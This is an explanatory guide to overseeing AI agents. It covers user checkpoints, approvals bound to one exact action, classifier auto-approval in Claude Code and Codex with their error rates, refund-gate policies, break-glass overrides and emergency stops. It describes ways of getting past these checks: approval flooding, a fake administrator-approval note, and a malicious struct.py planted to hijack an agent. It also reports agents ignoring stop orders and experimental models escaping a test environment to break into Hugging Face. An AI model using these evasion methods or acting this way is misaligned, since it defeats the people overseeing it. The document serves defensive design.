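Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one and lets people catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. For long tasks, people can also check progress at a few intermediate points. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to repeat 26 steps. A check at step 10 would reduce that to six.

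*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this trade-off to choose where to place user checkpoints. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The test covered ordinary mistakes that users could repair. An irreversible payment needs approval before it happens, even if a later check would save time.

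After an employee approves the plan "refund Farid for the armchair", the gate still has to check the actual call against the order and the amount.

A preview shows what an action would change. Coding agents often provide one as a diff, a comparison of a file before and after the edit. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review. This doesn't prove that previews cause better decisions, because careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

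The `npm run analyze` result also shows that displaying the relevant code is not enough. A prompt that stated the effect plainly, such as "sends build data to an outside server", would be easier to judge. The software that writes this description must determine the effect without relying on the agent, which is difficult when the command runs a whole program.

### Approving one exact action

An employee's approval of Farid's refund should authorise only one payment of $620 on order A-1090, made before 10:15. European payment rules already require something similar. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters for a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the recipient, and that changing either invalidates it.

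Their own design applies this to every argument of a tool call. The gate stores the call and writes the description from it. The user's phone then signs a hash of the stored call, and the gate can run only that call. In scripted tests, this stopped every attempt to change the action after approval or use the approval twice. Both attacks always worked when one approval covered a whole run or session.

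Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and could test eight of them for this protection. In four of those eight, an approved action could still be changed before it was executed.

Binding an approval to one action doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads the request. An attacker can exploit fatigue by having the agent send requests until the reviewer gives in. Kodathala and colleagues' design limits the rate of requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Even so, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human reviewer. None of the seven products they could test for flooding limited the number of requests within a run.

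### Second reviewers and planted requests

A shop could require two people to approve its largest refunds. If each independently catches a share *c* of harmful requests, together they catch:

1 − (1 − *c*)²

Two reviewers would catch 96% with *c* at 80%, but only about 25% with *c* at 13.6%, the rate from Anthropic's study, so two careless reviewers are still a poor safeguard. These figures are optimistic, because both people may miss the same kind of request, and each may rely on the other to read it. The second person is more useful if they check something different, for example by calling the customer while the first examines the order.

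The shop can measure how often its reviewers miss harmful requests by planting some among the real ones, as Anthropic did. The approval rate can't show this. The gate must give each planted request a mark that reviewers can't see, and it must never execute the request. Planting harmful requests may also keep reviewers alert by making such requests less rare, but none of these studies tested that.

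A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often employees approve requests they should reject. If employees catch all 10 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they catch all 30 in a larger test, the upper limit falls to about 10%. Both figures apply only to requests like the planted ones, so the tests should include an ordinary-looking $620 refund to the wrong customer as well as an obvious theft.

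## Letting a classifier approve actions

If employees approve most of the harmful requests they receive, a company could have a second model review requests instead. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic made it the default on most plans in August 2026. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order for checking each action, and its engineers' account of the design adds the two stages of the classifier:

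1. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code compares the call with the allow, ask and deny rules that the user or the company has written. A match usually settles the matter.
2. **Free actions.** Claude Code runs most read-only actions and file edits inside the project without review. Developers can inspect and reverse those edits through version control.
3. **Fast filter.** Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
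4. **Reasoned check.** If the filter flags the call, the classifier receives the same input again and reasons through it before giving a final answer.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow-rules, such as "any Python command". Narrower rules stay in force, so a permitted command with an unexpected argument can still run without reaching the classifier. Users can close this gap with a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, but this adds some delay.

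The classifier applies more than twenty default rules, written in plain English, against actions such as destroying data, leaking it or weakening security. It has to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. A clear request from the user lifts most blocks. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

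### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because an agent could write "the user implicitly approved this earlier" and cause the classifier to approve the action. It also removes tool output, which is risky because it can contain text from outsiders. If an agent follows a web page's instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the resulting call but not the page. The user didn't mention that address, which is reason enough to block the call.

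To test how easily a short text can mislead a judge, Ray added a 16-token note to harmful requests and changed nothing else. The note claimed an administrator's approval. With the blocking threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With only tool calls as input, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen input also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the input doesn't show whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up.

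Trusted software can supply some of the missing facts. When a proposed command would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Similarly, the shop's gate reads the price from the order records.

Delegation needs an extra check because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the real user's request.

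### The first published error rates

Anthropic's first results cover three sets of actions:

| | False blocks on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone later flagged it. Anthropic generated the leaks, many of them disguised. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so its current error rates may differ.

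If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the filter flagged about 850 of them and the reasoned check released about 810 of those. But the reasoned check also releases harmful actions. Of 100 overeager actions, the filter misses about 7, and the reasoned check releases another 10 that the filter caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

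The 17% figure is imprecise. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

As with the shop's email judge, most blocks may still be mistaken. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless calls. The share of sessions with a denial doesn't show that any of the blocked actions were dangerous, though *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful. The article reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls would also have about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

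### Later tests and who paid for them

In the Anthropic-funded study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has since reported results from attacks, real use and prompt injections.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the attacks in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Neither company disclosed who paid in its account of the pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

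Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks, so the miss rate for new ones may be higher than 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods but gives no error rates, so these figures come from Anthropic alone.

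Anthropic made the production comparison itself, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This difference may partly reflect how people choose a mode. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, where a mistake can do the most damage. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review are equally good. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

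Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with no review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the Codex result may be out of date.

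The test provides little evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With all permission checks off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Auto-review had more attacks to stop on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cut the successful ones by about 69%. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than testing a new one. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence.

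### An attack designed for auto mode

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm everything, but he wants independent evidence on prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals data. Each command looks like ordinary setup work, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch the attack. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

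Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack of this general kind by security researcher Johann Rehberger. The agent unpacks an archive and then runs code that imports Python's standard `base64` module. The import also runs a file from the archive, `struct.py`, that contains the attacker's code. Rehberger claims that the attack works 80% of the time. In a few cases, according to Willison, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

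Rehberger's result does not contradict the zero in Trajectory Labs' test. The attacks in that test were fixed in advance and optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Rehberger looked for a weakness in auto mode. His result is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, it asks for approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

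*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times.

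The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives more context than Anthropic's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts itself. The extra context can help the reviewer see where a job number came from, but it can also expose the reviewer to text written by an attacker.

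OpenAI ran its own evaluation, using GPT-5.4 as the reviewer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% refused |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three main categories | 0.7% missed |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 9.8% missed |

The 0.9% is a false-block rate only if users were right to approve every one of those requests. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it excludes actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues explain most of the extra misses in the last row as actions that were not serious enough to block, often in the researchers' judgement too. That may be reasonable, but the result then depends on how serious an action must be for OpenAI to want it blocked.

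Auto-review covers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or write a request that looks innocent. They also found cases in which people or other models misled the reviewer into approving commands.

### The trade-off between false blocks and misses

When a gate blocks every call that scores at or above a threshold, lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more permitted calls.

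Ray describes the best possible trade-off with a result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let *x* be everything the judge receives about a call. The best rule ranks calls by their likelihood ratio:

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* | forbidden) / P(*x* | permitted)

If a phrase appears in 30% of forbidden emails and 1% of permitted ones, its ratio is 30. The gate blocks calls in order, starting with the highest ratio, until the miss rate falls to the target. This order prevents the most misses per false block, so it gives the lowest false-block rate for each miss rate.

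Combining judges or adding another stage can't get below this curve if they all use the same information. A better model can get closer to the curve, and new information, such as the check for unsaved changes, can lower it.

Anthropic's two stages offer a choice between fewer false blocks and fewer misses. If 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the reasoned check avoids about 809 false blocks but misses about one more dangerous call. It is worth using only if a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks. That is probably true when the missed call deletes a test file, but not when it deletes a customer database.

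### Calibrating to a target miss rate

A company may want to fix the miss rate first and accept whatever number of false blocks follows. Ray uses conformal risk control, a method that sets the threshold from examples of forbidden calls. In its standard form, with *n* examples and a target miss rate *δ*, the gate uses the highest threshold for which:

(missed examples + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *δ*

The added 1 accounts for the next, unseen forbidden call. The method keeps the average miss rate at or below the target for any distribution of scores, as long as future forbidden calls resemble the examples.

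Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. To meet a 5% target, every judge had to block everything.

The small number of examples explains this result, which would have been the same for a perfect judge. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, so each calibration used only 17 or 18 attackers' goals. Even a judge that missed none of 18 would score 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the target. Only blocking everything could meet the target.

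At a 10% target, the thresholds depended on the judges' quality. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model and one of the better judges, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met. The judges had only the text of each instruction, not a full tool call with its history, and might do better with more context.

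The formula also gives the minimum number of examples:

*n* ≥ 1/*δ* − 1

A 5% target needs at least 19 examples, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions could not support a target below 1.9%, even if the classifier caught them all. Real examples are scarce because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous and someone to notice.

Attackers can also make future calls unlike the examples. Suppose they can raise the judge's miss rate by at most *η* by changing the text it receives. If the company calibrated for a total risk of *δ* over *H* actions, Ray shows that the risk under attack is at most *δ* + *Hη*. With *δ* at 5%, *H* at 20 and *η* at 20 percentage points, this bound is 405%, so it no longer limits the risk.

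### Risk over a session

A small chance of error on each action adds up over a long session. If each action is dangerous with probability *q*, the classifier misses a dangerous action with probability *β*, and all of these events are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *H* actions is:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*

For 1,000 actions, of which one in a thousand is dangerous on average:

| Check | Miss rate | Chance of at least one miss |
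|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% |
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 86.4% | 58% |
| Classifier on the same commands | 11% | 10% |
| Classifier needed for a 1% risk | 1% | 1% |

The testers' approval would therefore have been little better than no check. The classifier is much better, but it would still have a 67% chance of missing at least once in ten such sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would also wrongly block about four actions per session.

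The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and real errors are not independent. A classifier that misreads one request as consent to delete files may repeat the mistake throughout the session. At the same average miss rate, the misses would then be concentrated in fewer sessions. An attacker who finds one disguise that works can reuse it in every session.

### Hard denies

Anthropic has a stricter "hard deny" category for actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. By default, it covers sending data or secrets to outside destinations. To go ahead anyway, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

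Despite the name, a model enforces these rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, each entry is a sentence in ordinary language, which the classifier interprets. The category prevents one important error, treating a vague request as consent. But the classifier must still detect that a command would send data out, and it may fail to do so if the harmful code is hidden in a file.

Ordinary code applies the deny rules in Claude Code's permission settings before the classifier runs, and neither the user's request nor the classifier can override them. Anthropic recommends deny rules for actions that must never run. It also warns that compaction can remove a boundary the user stated in conversation, such as "don't push", as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction.

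Configuration mistakes can weaken the classifier's rules too. If an administrator writes a new list of hard denies and leaves out the marker that includes the defaults, the built-in rule against leaking data is lost. A developer's personal exception can override the company's rule for ordinary blocks, which a user's request can lift.

Deny rules can't replace the classifier, because they match only the form of a call. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in their instruction files with Claude Code's built-in controls. By an automated count, those controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires checking the content of a file, which no permission pattern does.

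### Which rules the shop can leave to a classifier

The shop should keep rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 in code. They depend on amounts, order numbers and recorded withdrawals, so a classifier would only add errors to checks that otherwise have none. Rule 4 needs both code, to compare the refund with $500, and an employee, to decide whether to approve it. A classifier could reject obviously fraudulent requests before they reach the employee, but its approval should not release the money, because no published test covers refunds.

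Rule 6 needs a classifier. If 20 emails to outsiders contain personal data and the classifier misses 11% of them, about two will get through. An organization that can accept this can use the classifier and limit the damage with a fixed list of permitted recipients. One that handles medical records probably can't, and should use the stricter ban on emailing outsiders after a record lookup.

When a rule needs both a fixed check and a classifier, the fixed check should run first, and the classifier should only be able to block additional actions. According to Vorwerck, for example, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny the most dangerous commands in their settings, such as deleting whole folders, and have the classifier judge the rest.

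## Emergency overrides: lifting a limit and stopping an agent

Sometimes the right action breaks one of the shop's rules. If a fault charges 300 customers twice, the shop owes them far more than rule 3 lets the agent refund in a day. A break-glass override lets an authorised person lift a limit for a short time and records that they did so. An emergency stop halts a running agent and withdraws its access, including access that the rules would normally allow.

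### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Break-glass access is named after fire alarms behind a small pane of glass. Anyone can reach the alarm, but the broken pane shows that someone did. Hospitals normally restrict a patient's record to the staff treating that patient, but an emergency doctor may need to know at once what drugs a new, unconscious patient is taking. Break-glass access lets her open the record by giving a reason, and the hospital later checks whether the reason was good.

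Break-glass access relies on deterrence, because a doctor's use of it is reviewed only after the doctor has read the record. This tradeoff is reasonable in a hospital, where wrongly refusing access can kill a patient and managers can discipline anyone who abuses the exception. Nobody can discipline an AI agent, so a person has to invoke the override for it.

Generic Break Glass, a model from access control research, adds overrides to whatever access rules a system already has. Its developers have applied it to rules based on people's roles, rules based on attributes of the user and the record, and rules about the steps of a business process. A company can therefore keep its ordinary rules strict and write separate conditions for emergencies.

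Exceptions can become routine, as Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg found in a 2006 study of access logs from a hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and the recorded reasons were so uninformative.

Reviews quickly become impossible when exceptions are common. If 1,000 hospital employees each use an exception once a day and a review takes five minutes, the hospital needs about 83 hours of reviewing every day. The shop would have a similar problem on a smaller scale if its refunds passed $2,000 every Monday. Managers would soon sign the Monday override out of habit, as people do with routine approvals. The shop should instead raise the Monday cap through an ordinary change to the bundle, which goes through the tests that an override skips.

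### Designing an override

The broker that He and Yu built to carry out approved actions also accepts emergency overrides from people. A certified operator signs an override request, and the broker checks the signature against a separate set of administrative keys that no agent can use. It applies the override only if an emergency policy allows it. Every override raises an alert and leaves a permanent record.

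He and Yu count operators among the people who might misuse the system, since a dishonest operator could claim a false emergency. Their proof that agents cannot act without a valid certificate excludes overrides, so it does not cover an agent that persuades an operator to sign one. Their tests did not include the emergency path either. They also don't specify how long an override lasts or how many people must sign it, so the shop has to decide both.

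| Part | The shop's choice | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Duplicate charges in the payment provider's records | An invented emergency |
| Authorised people | The finance manager asks, the duty manager signs | One dishonest or deceived employee |
| Credentials | A hardware key for each manager | An agent that signs its own request |
| Scope | Rule 3, for listed payments only | Unrelated refunds during the emergency |
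| Expiry | Two hours, by the gate's clock | An exception that everyone forgets |
| Alert | A phone message to the owner | An override that only the signers know about |
| Record | The reason, the signers, the list and each refund | Disputes about who did what |
| Review | A third person, the next working day | Misuse and habit |
| Restoration | A test that the old cap works again | A limit that stays lifted |

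The managers should be most suspicious of the trigger for the override, because a hijacked agent could report a fault that never happened and press them to sign quickly. They should start from the payment provider's records and disregard the agent's account of those records.

Whether to require two people depends on how much harm a delay could do. A doctor decides alone because the patient could die while she looks for a colleague. Customers who are owed $80 can wait an hour while the shop finds a second manager.

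A code sent by email is a poor credential if the company's agents can read email. A hardware key is a small device that signs only when its owner touches it, so an agent can't produce the signature on its own. The signature must cover the exact terms of the override, including the list and the expiry time. Otherwise someone could add names to the list after the manager signs.

### Refunding $24,000 under a $2,000 cap

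One Tuesday the shop finds that a fault at the checkout has charged 300 customers twice for orders of $80 each. It owes them 300 × $80 = $24,000. Under rule 3 the agent could repay only 25 customers a day. Repaying them all would take 12 days, during which the agent could give nobody else a refund.

Once engineers have repaired the checkout, the shop should ask whether this job needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks. These 300 identical refunds require no judgement, so an ordinary script could send them. The script can use the same override as the agent, and it should still go through the gate, because scripts have bugs too and the gate needs a record of what they pay.

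#### Keeping rules 1 and 2

Rule 2 allows only one refund per order, so it can block a refund the shop owes. Suppose Ana was charged twice for her $80 order and also returns the goods next week. She is owed two refunds of $80. Rule 1 allows both because each equals the price, but rule 2 would block the second because the shop has already refunded her order.

The shop can avoid this by recording each duplicate charge as a separate payment, with its own number (such as A-1042-D), a price of $80 and no refunds so far. Rules 1 and 2 then apply to that payment, so nobody can get more than $80 back for it or have it refunded twice. Ana's original order remains eligible for an ordinary refund.

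#### Writing the exception

Because a forbid in Cedar overrides every permit, the exception has to go inside rule 3:

```
// Rule 3: refunds total at most $2,000 a day,
// except for payments covered by a signed override.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
unless {
    (context has today &&
     context.today + context.amount <= 200000) ||
    (context has override_left &&
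     context.amount == 8000 &&
     context.amount <= context.override_left)
};
```

The gate supplies `override_left` only for a payment on the signed list, and only between 14:00 and 16:00. If the gate cannot find the list or check the signature, it leaves the field out and the ordinary cap applies. The field starts at $24,000 and falls with each refund made under the override. All other refunds count against the usual $2,000 budget. Money is reserved from the relevant budget before each payment.

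There are simpler ways to get the $24,000 out, but they expose the shop to much larger losses if someone has hijacked the agent:

| Override | The most a hijacked agent could misdirect that afternoon |
|---|---|
| Switch off the gate | Whatever the payment provider will let through |
| Suspend rule 3 | Up to $500 on every order not yet refunded |
| Raise the cap to $26,000 for all orders | $26,000 |
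| Add $24,000 for the 300 listed payments | $2,000, plus $80 for each payment listed by mistake |

The added risk of the last option depends almost entirely on how accurate the list is. The finance manager can build it by searching the provider's records for orders with two successful charges. She should then remove customers who have already recovered the money through their bank. If ten of the listed customers had paid only once, the shop would lose $800.

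#### Two hours later

Three hundred refunds in two hours means one every 24 seconds. If the shop also had a rate limit of 20 refunds an hour, the agent could issue only 40 in that time, so the managers have to check which other limits apply before they sign. They could start with ten refunds and compare them with the provider's records, so that a wrong amount or a faulty list would affect ten customers instead of 300.

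Suppose that by 16:00 the provider has confirmed 288 refunds. Rule 2 has blocked another five because an employee had already paid them by hand, and the provider has not replied about the remaining seven. The gate counts those seven as spent, which brings the total to 295 × $80 = $23,600. The last $400 of the override budget expires. If the provider later confirms that it will never process two of the seven, the agent can refund those customers the next day under the ordinary cap.

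Credentials can outlast the override. If an override ends at 16:00, a 15-minute AWS credential issued at 15:59 would work until 16:14. An organization that uses such credentials should stop issuing them at 15:45 or have the broker recheck the time when it forwards each call.

The shop can confirm that the cap is back by requesting a decision from Cedar without issuing a refund. With $1,950 already refunded that day, an $80 refund on a listed payment should be denied, with rule 3 as the only reason. The reviewer then accounts for all 300 payments and checks whether the emergency exposed a fault in the rules. Here it did, because the bundle had no way to represent a duplicate charge.

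### Limits that nobody should lift

An override should never be able to switch off its own record or alert, extend itself, or give an agent the power to sign, because one successful fraud would then be enough to hide all later ones.

For other limits, the shop can ask whether any emergency would justify an exception and, if so, whether a person could handle it instead of the agent. If a product turns out to be dangerous, the shop may have to warn customers who have withdrawn access. Rule 5 forbids the agent to send that warning, but an employee can send it. An employee can also phone an ambulance crew with an injured customer's address, so rule 6 needs no exception either. If a customer deserves more than the purchase price, a manager can pay compensation separately, which leaves rule 1 intact.

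Rule 4 already has its own approval step. That leaves rule 3, where processing 300 refunds by hand, at two minutes each, would take one employee ten hours. Only rule 3 in the bundle has an override clause, so nobody can lift the other rules by signing off.

These limits are not permanent, since someone who can install a new version of the bundle can delete rule 1. But that takes longer, involves more people and has to pass the tests, so a manager under pressure at 2 a.m. cannot do it alone. A hospital could not be as strict, because it can't foresee every reason a doctor might need a record, and the record may be the only source of the information. Absolute limits are easier to justify when the agent has a narrow job and employees can take over from it.

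### When the policy service is down

He and Yu propose their emergency path for failures such as a network outage or lost contact with the service that announces revocations. But the broker has to verify the operator's signature, and the record goes into the broker's database. The path can therefore help when the revocation service is unreachable, but an operator could not use it if the broker or its database had failed.

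An override also fails if something it depends on is broken. The managers can't use their keys if they log in through a server that the agent has shut down. The shop needs a second route that shares as little as possible with the first, such as a separate account on the payment provider's website. Two managers could each hold half of the login details, and the provider could set a daily limit on the account.

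During the outage, the agent stays blocked and the managers make only the payments that cannot wait. They write down the order, amount and time of each one. Before the gate restarts, someone must enter these payments in the shop's records. Otherwise the gate would start with old totals, and rule 2 would allow a second refund to customers the managers had already paid.

An attacker might cause an outage to push staff into using the emergency account, so the account needs its own limit and alert. Staff also need to practice using it, because passwords expire and people who know the procedure leave. A shop that makes one small refund through the account every few months will find such problems before an emergency.

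### Stopping an agent

Summer Yue found with her email assistant that ordering an agent to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. An emergency stop therefore has to work even when the model doesn't follow instructions.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Earlier NCSC guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, asked organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, along with who owns it, approves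 its access, monitors it and reviews incidents.

Stopping should be much easier than lifting a limit. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone has to be able to do it "immediately, without a meeting". A simple comparison supports him. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is doing harm, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping an agent that is working properly. An employee should stop the agent if:

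*p* × *L* > *C*

If a needless stop costs the shop $50 in staff time and a hijacked agent could misdirect $2,000, stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hijack is above 2.5%. A single employee should be able to stop the agent on suspicion, and nobody should blame her if she is wrong. Automatic triggers such as circuit breakers can use the same switch.

#### What each step stops

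No single action stops everything an agent has set in motion:

| Step | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Have the gate refuse all the agent's calls | New refunds and emails | Calls already sent, or sent by another route |
| Revoke its credentials | Calls to systems that check for revocation | Calls to systems that check only the expiry time |
| Cut its network connections | Traffic from its sandbox | Jobs it has started on other machines |
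| Cut its access to the model | New decisions | Scripts that are already running |
| End its processes | Scripts in the sandbox | Scheduled jobs and sub-agents elsewhere |

The shop should start with the gate, because one setting there blocks every tool that can do damage. If it cut off only the model, a running script could still use a working credential. The shop should copy the sandbox's files and logs before deleting it, because they may be the only evidence of what happened. It should also look for accounts, keys and scheduled jobs that the agent created, which could restart the trouble later.

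He and Yu's revocation number shows why the order matters. Raising it cancels every agent's outstanding certificates, including those of agents that are working properly, but doesn't prevent the suspect agent from requesting a new certificate with the new number. The shop needs a separate switch for each agent that makes the gate refuse that agent's new requests, and can use the revocation number to clear old approvals.

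A credential the broker has already issued may also keep working until it expires. The agent never receives the credential, so this matters mainly if someone has stolen it.

#### Finding out that the agent is yours

A shutdown control doesn't help an operator who doesn't know that its own agent is causing the harm. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) recounts how experimental OpenAI models left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't establish until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

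In its interim advice, the NCSC also addresses this delay. It asks organisations whose agents contact other companies' systems to make it as easy as possible for those companies to tell where the activity comes from. For example, an agent could send its operator's name and an emergency phone number with every request. This helps when an agent makes a mistake, but a hijacked agent may omit these details, so the operator also needs its own logs of outgoing connections.

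The victim has fewer options than the operator. It can block traffic and cancel its own credentials but cannot reach the agent's gate or model. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves victims too exposed.

### Sub-agents and payments already sent

If the refund agent has delegated work, stopping it may leave its sub-agents running. The shop could work through a list and stop each one, but a sub-agent might start another while this is going on. The solution resembles the shared budget, in which every action counts against all the agents above the one that takes it. The gate keeps a stop flag for each agent and allows an action only if:

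stopped(*q*) = false, for the acting agent and for every agent *q* above it

One flag at the top then blocks the whole tree, including any sub-agent that starts later. The gate must record which agent started which, without relying on the agents to report it. A sub-agent on another company's servers may never pass through the shop's gate. The shop then has to revoke the access it gave that company and ask the company to stop the agent.

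Payments need separate treatment because a stop cannot undo them. Suppose an employee stops the agent at 10:00, when it has 14 refunds in progress:

| State at 10:00 | Refunds | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | 2 | Cancels them |
| Approved but not sent | 4 | Cancels the certificates and releases the reserved money |
| Sent, with no reply | 3 | Keeps the money reserved and asks the provider |
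| Completed | 5 | Checks them and tries to recover any that were wrong |

The three refunds without a reply may still go through minutes after the stop. To check whether they did, the shop needs a working connection to the payment provider, so revoking all its credentials would be a mistake. Employees can check payments with a read-only credential that the agent has never had. The component that keeps the accounts should also keep running after the agent stops.

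A sudden halt can leave other work half done. Some of the five customers may have their money but no email about it, which an employee can fix using the log. But stopping an agent at the wrong step while it replaces a company's servers could cause an outage. Such agents need both an orderly stop, in which the agent finishes or reverses its current step, and an immediate stop, which blocks everything. An orderly stop suits an agent that has made a mistake, but it gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

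Restarting should require more care than stopping. If a customer's email contained instructions that hijacked the agent, those instructions are still in its conversation, and the agent may follow them again if it resumes there. The shop should start a new session with new credentials and give the agent the unfinished cases one at a time. Before restarting, it should find the cause, or at least lower the daily cap until it does.

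### Laws on shutting AI systems down

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can stop them in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. These duties will apply once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the idea of a safe state is useful for any agent that can leave work half done.

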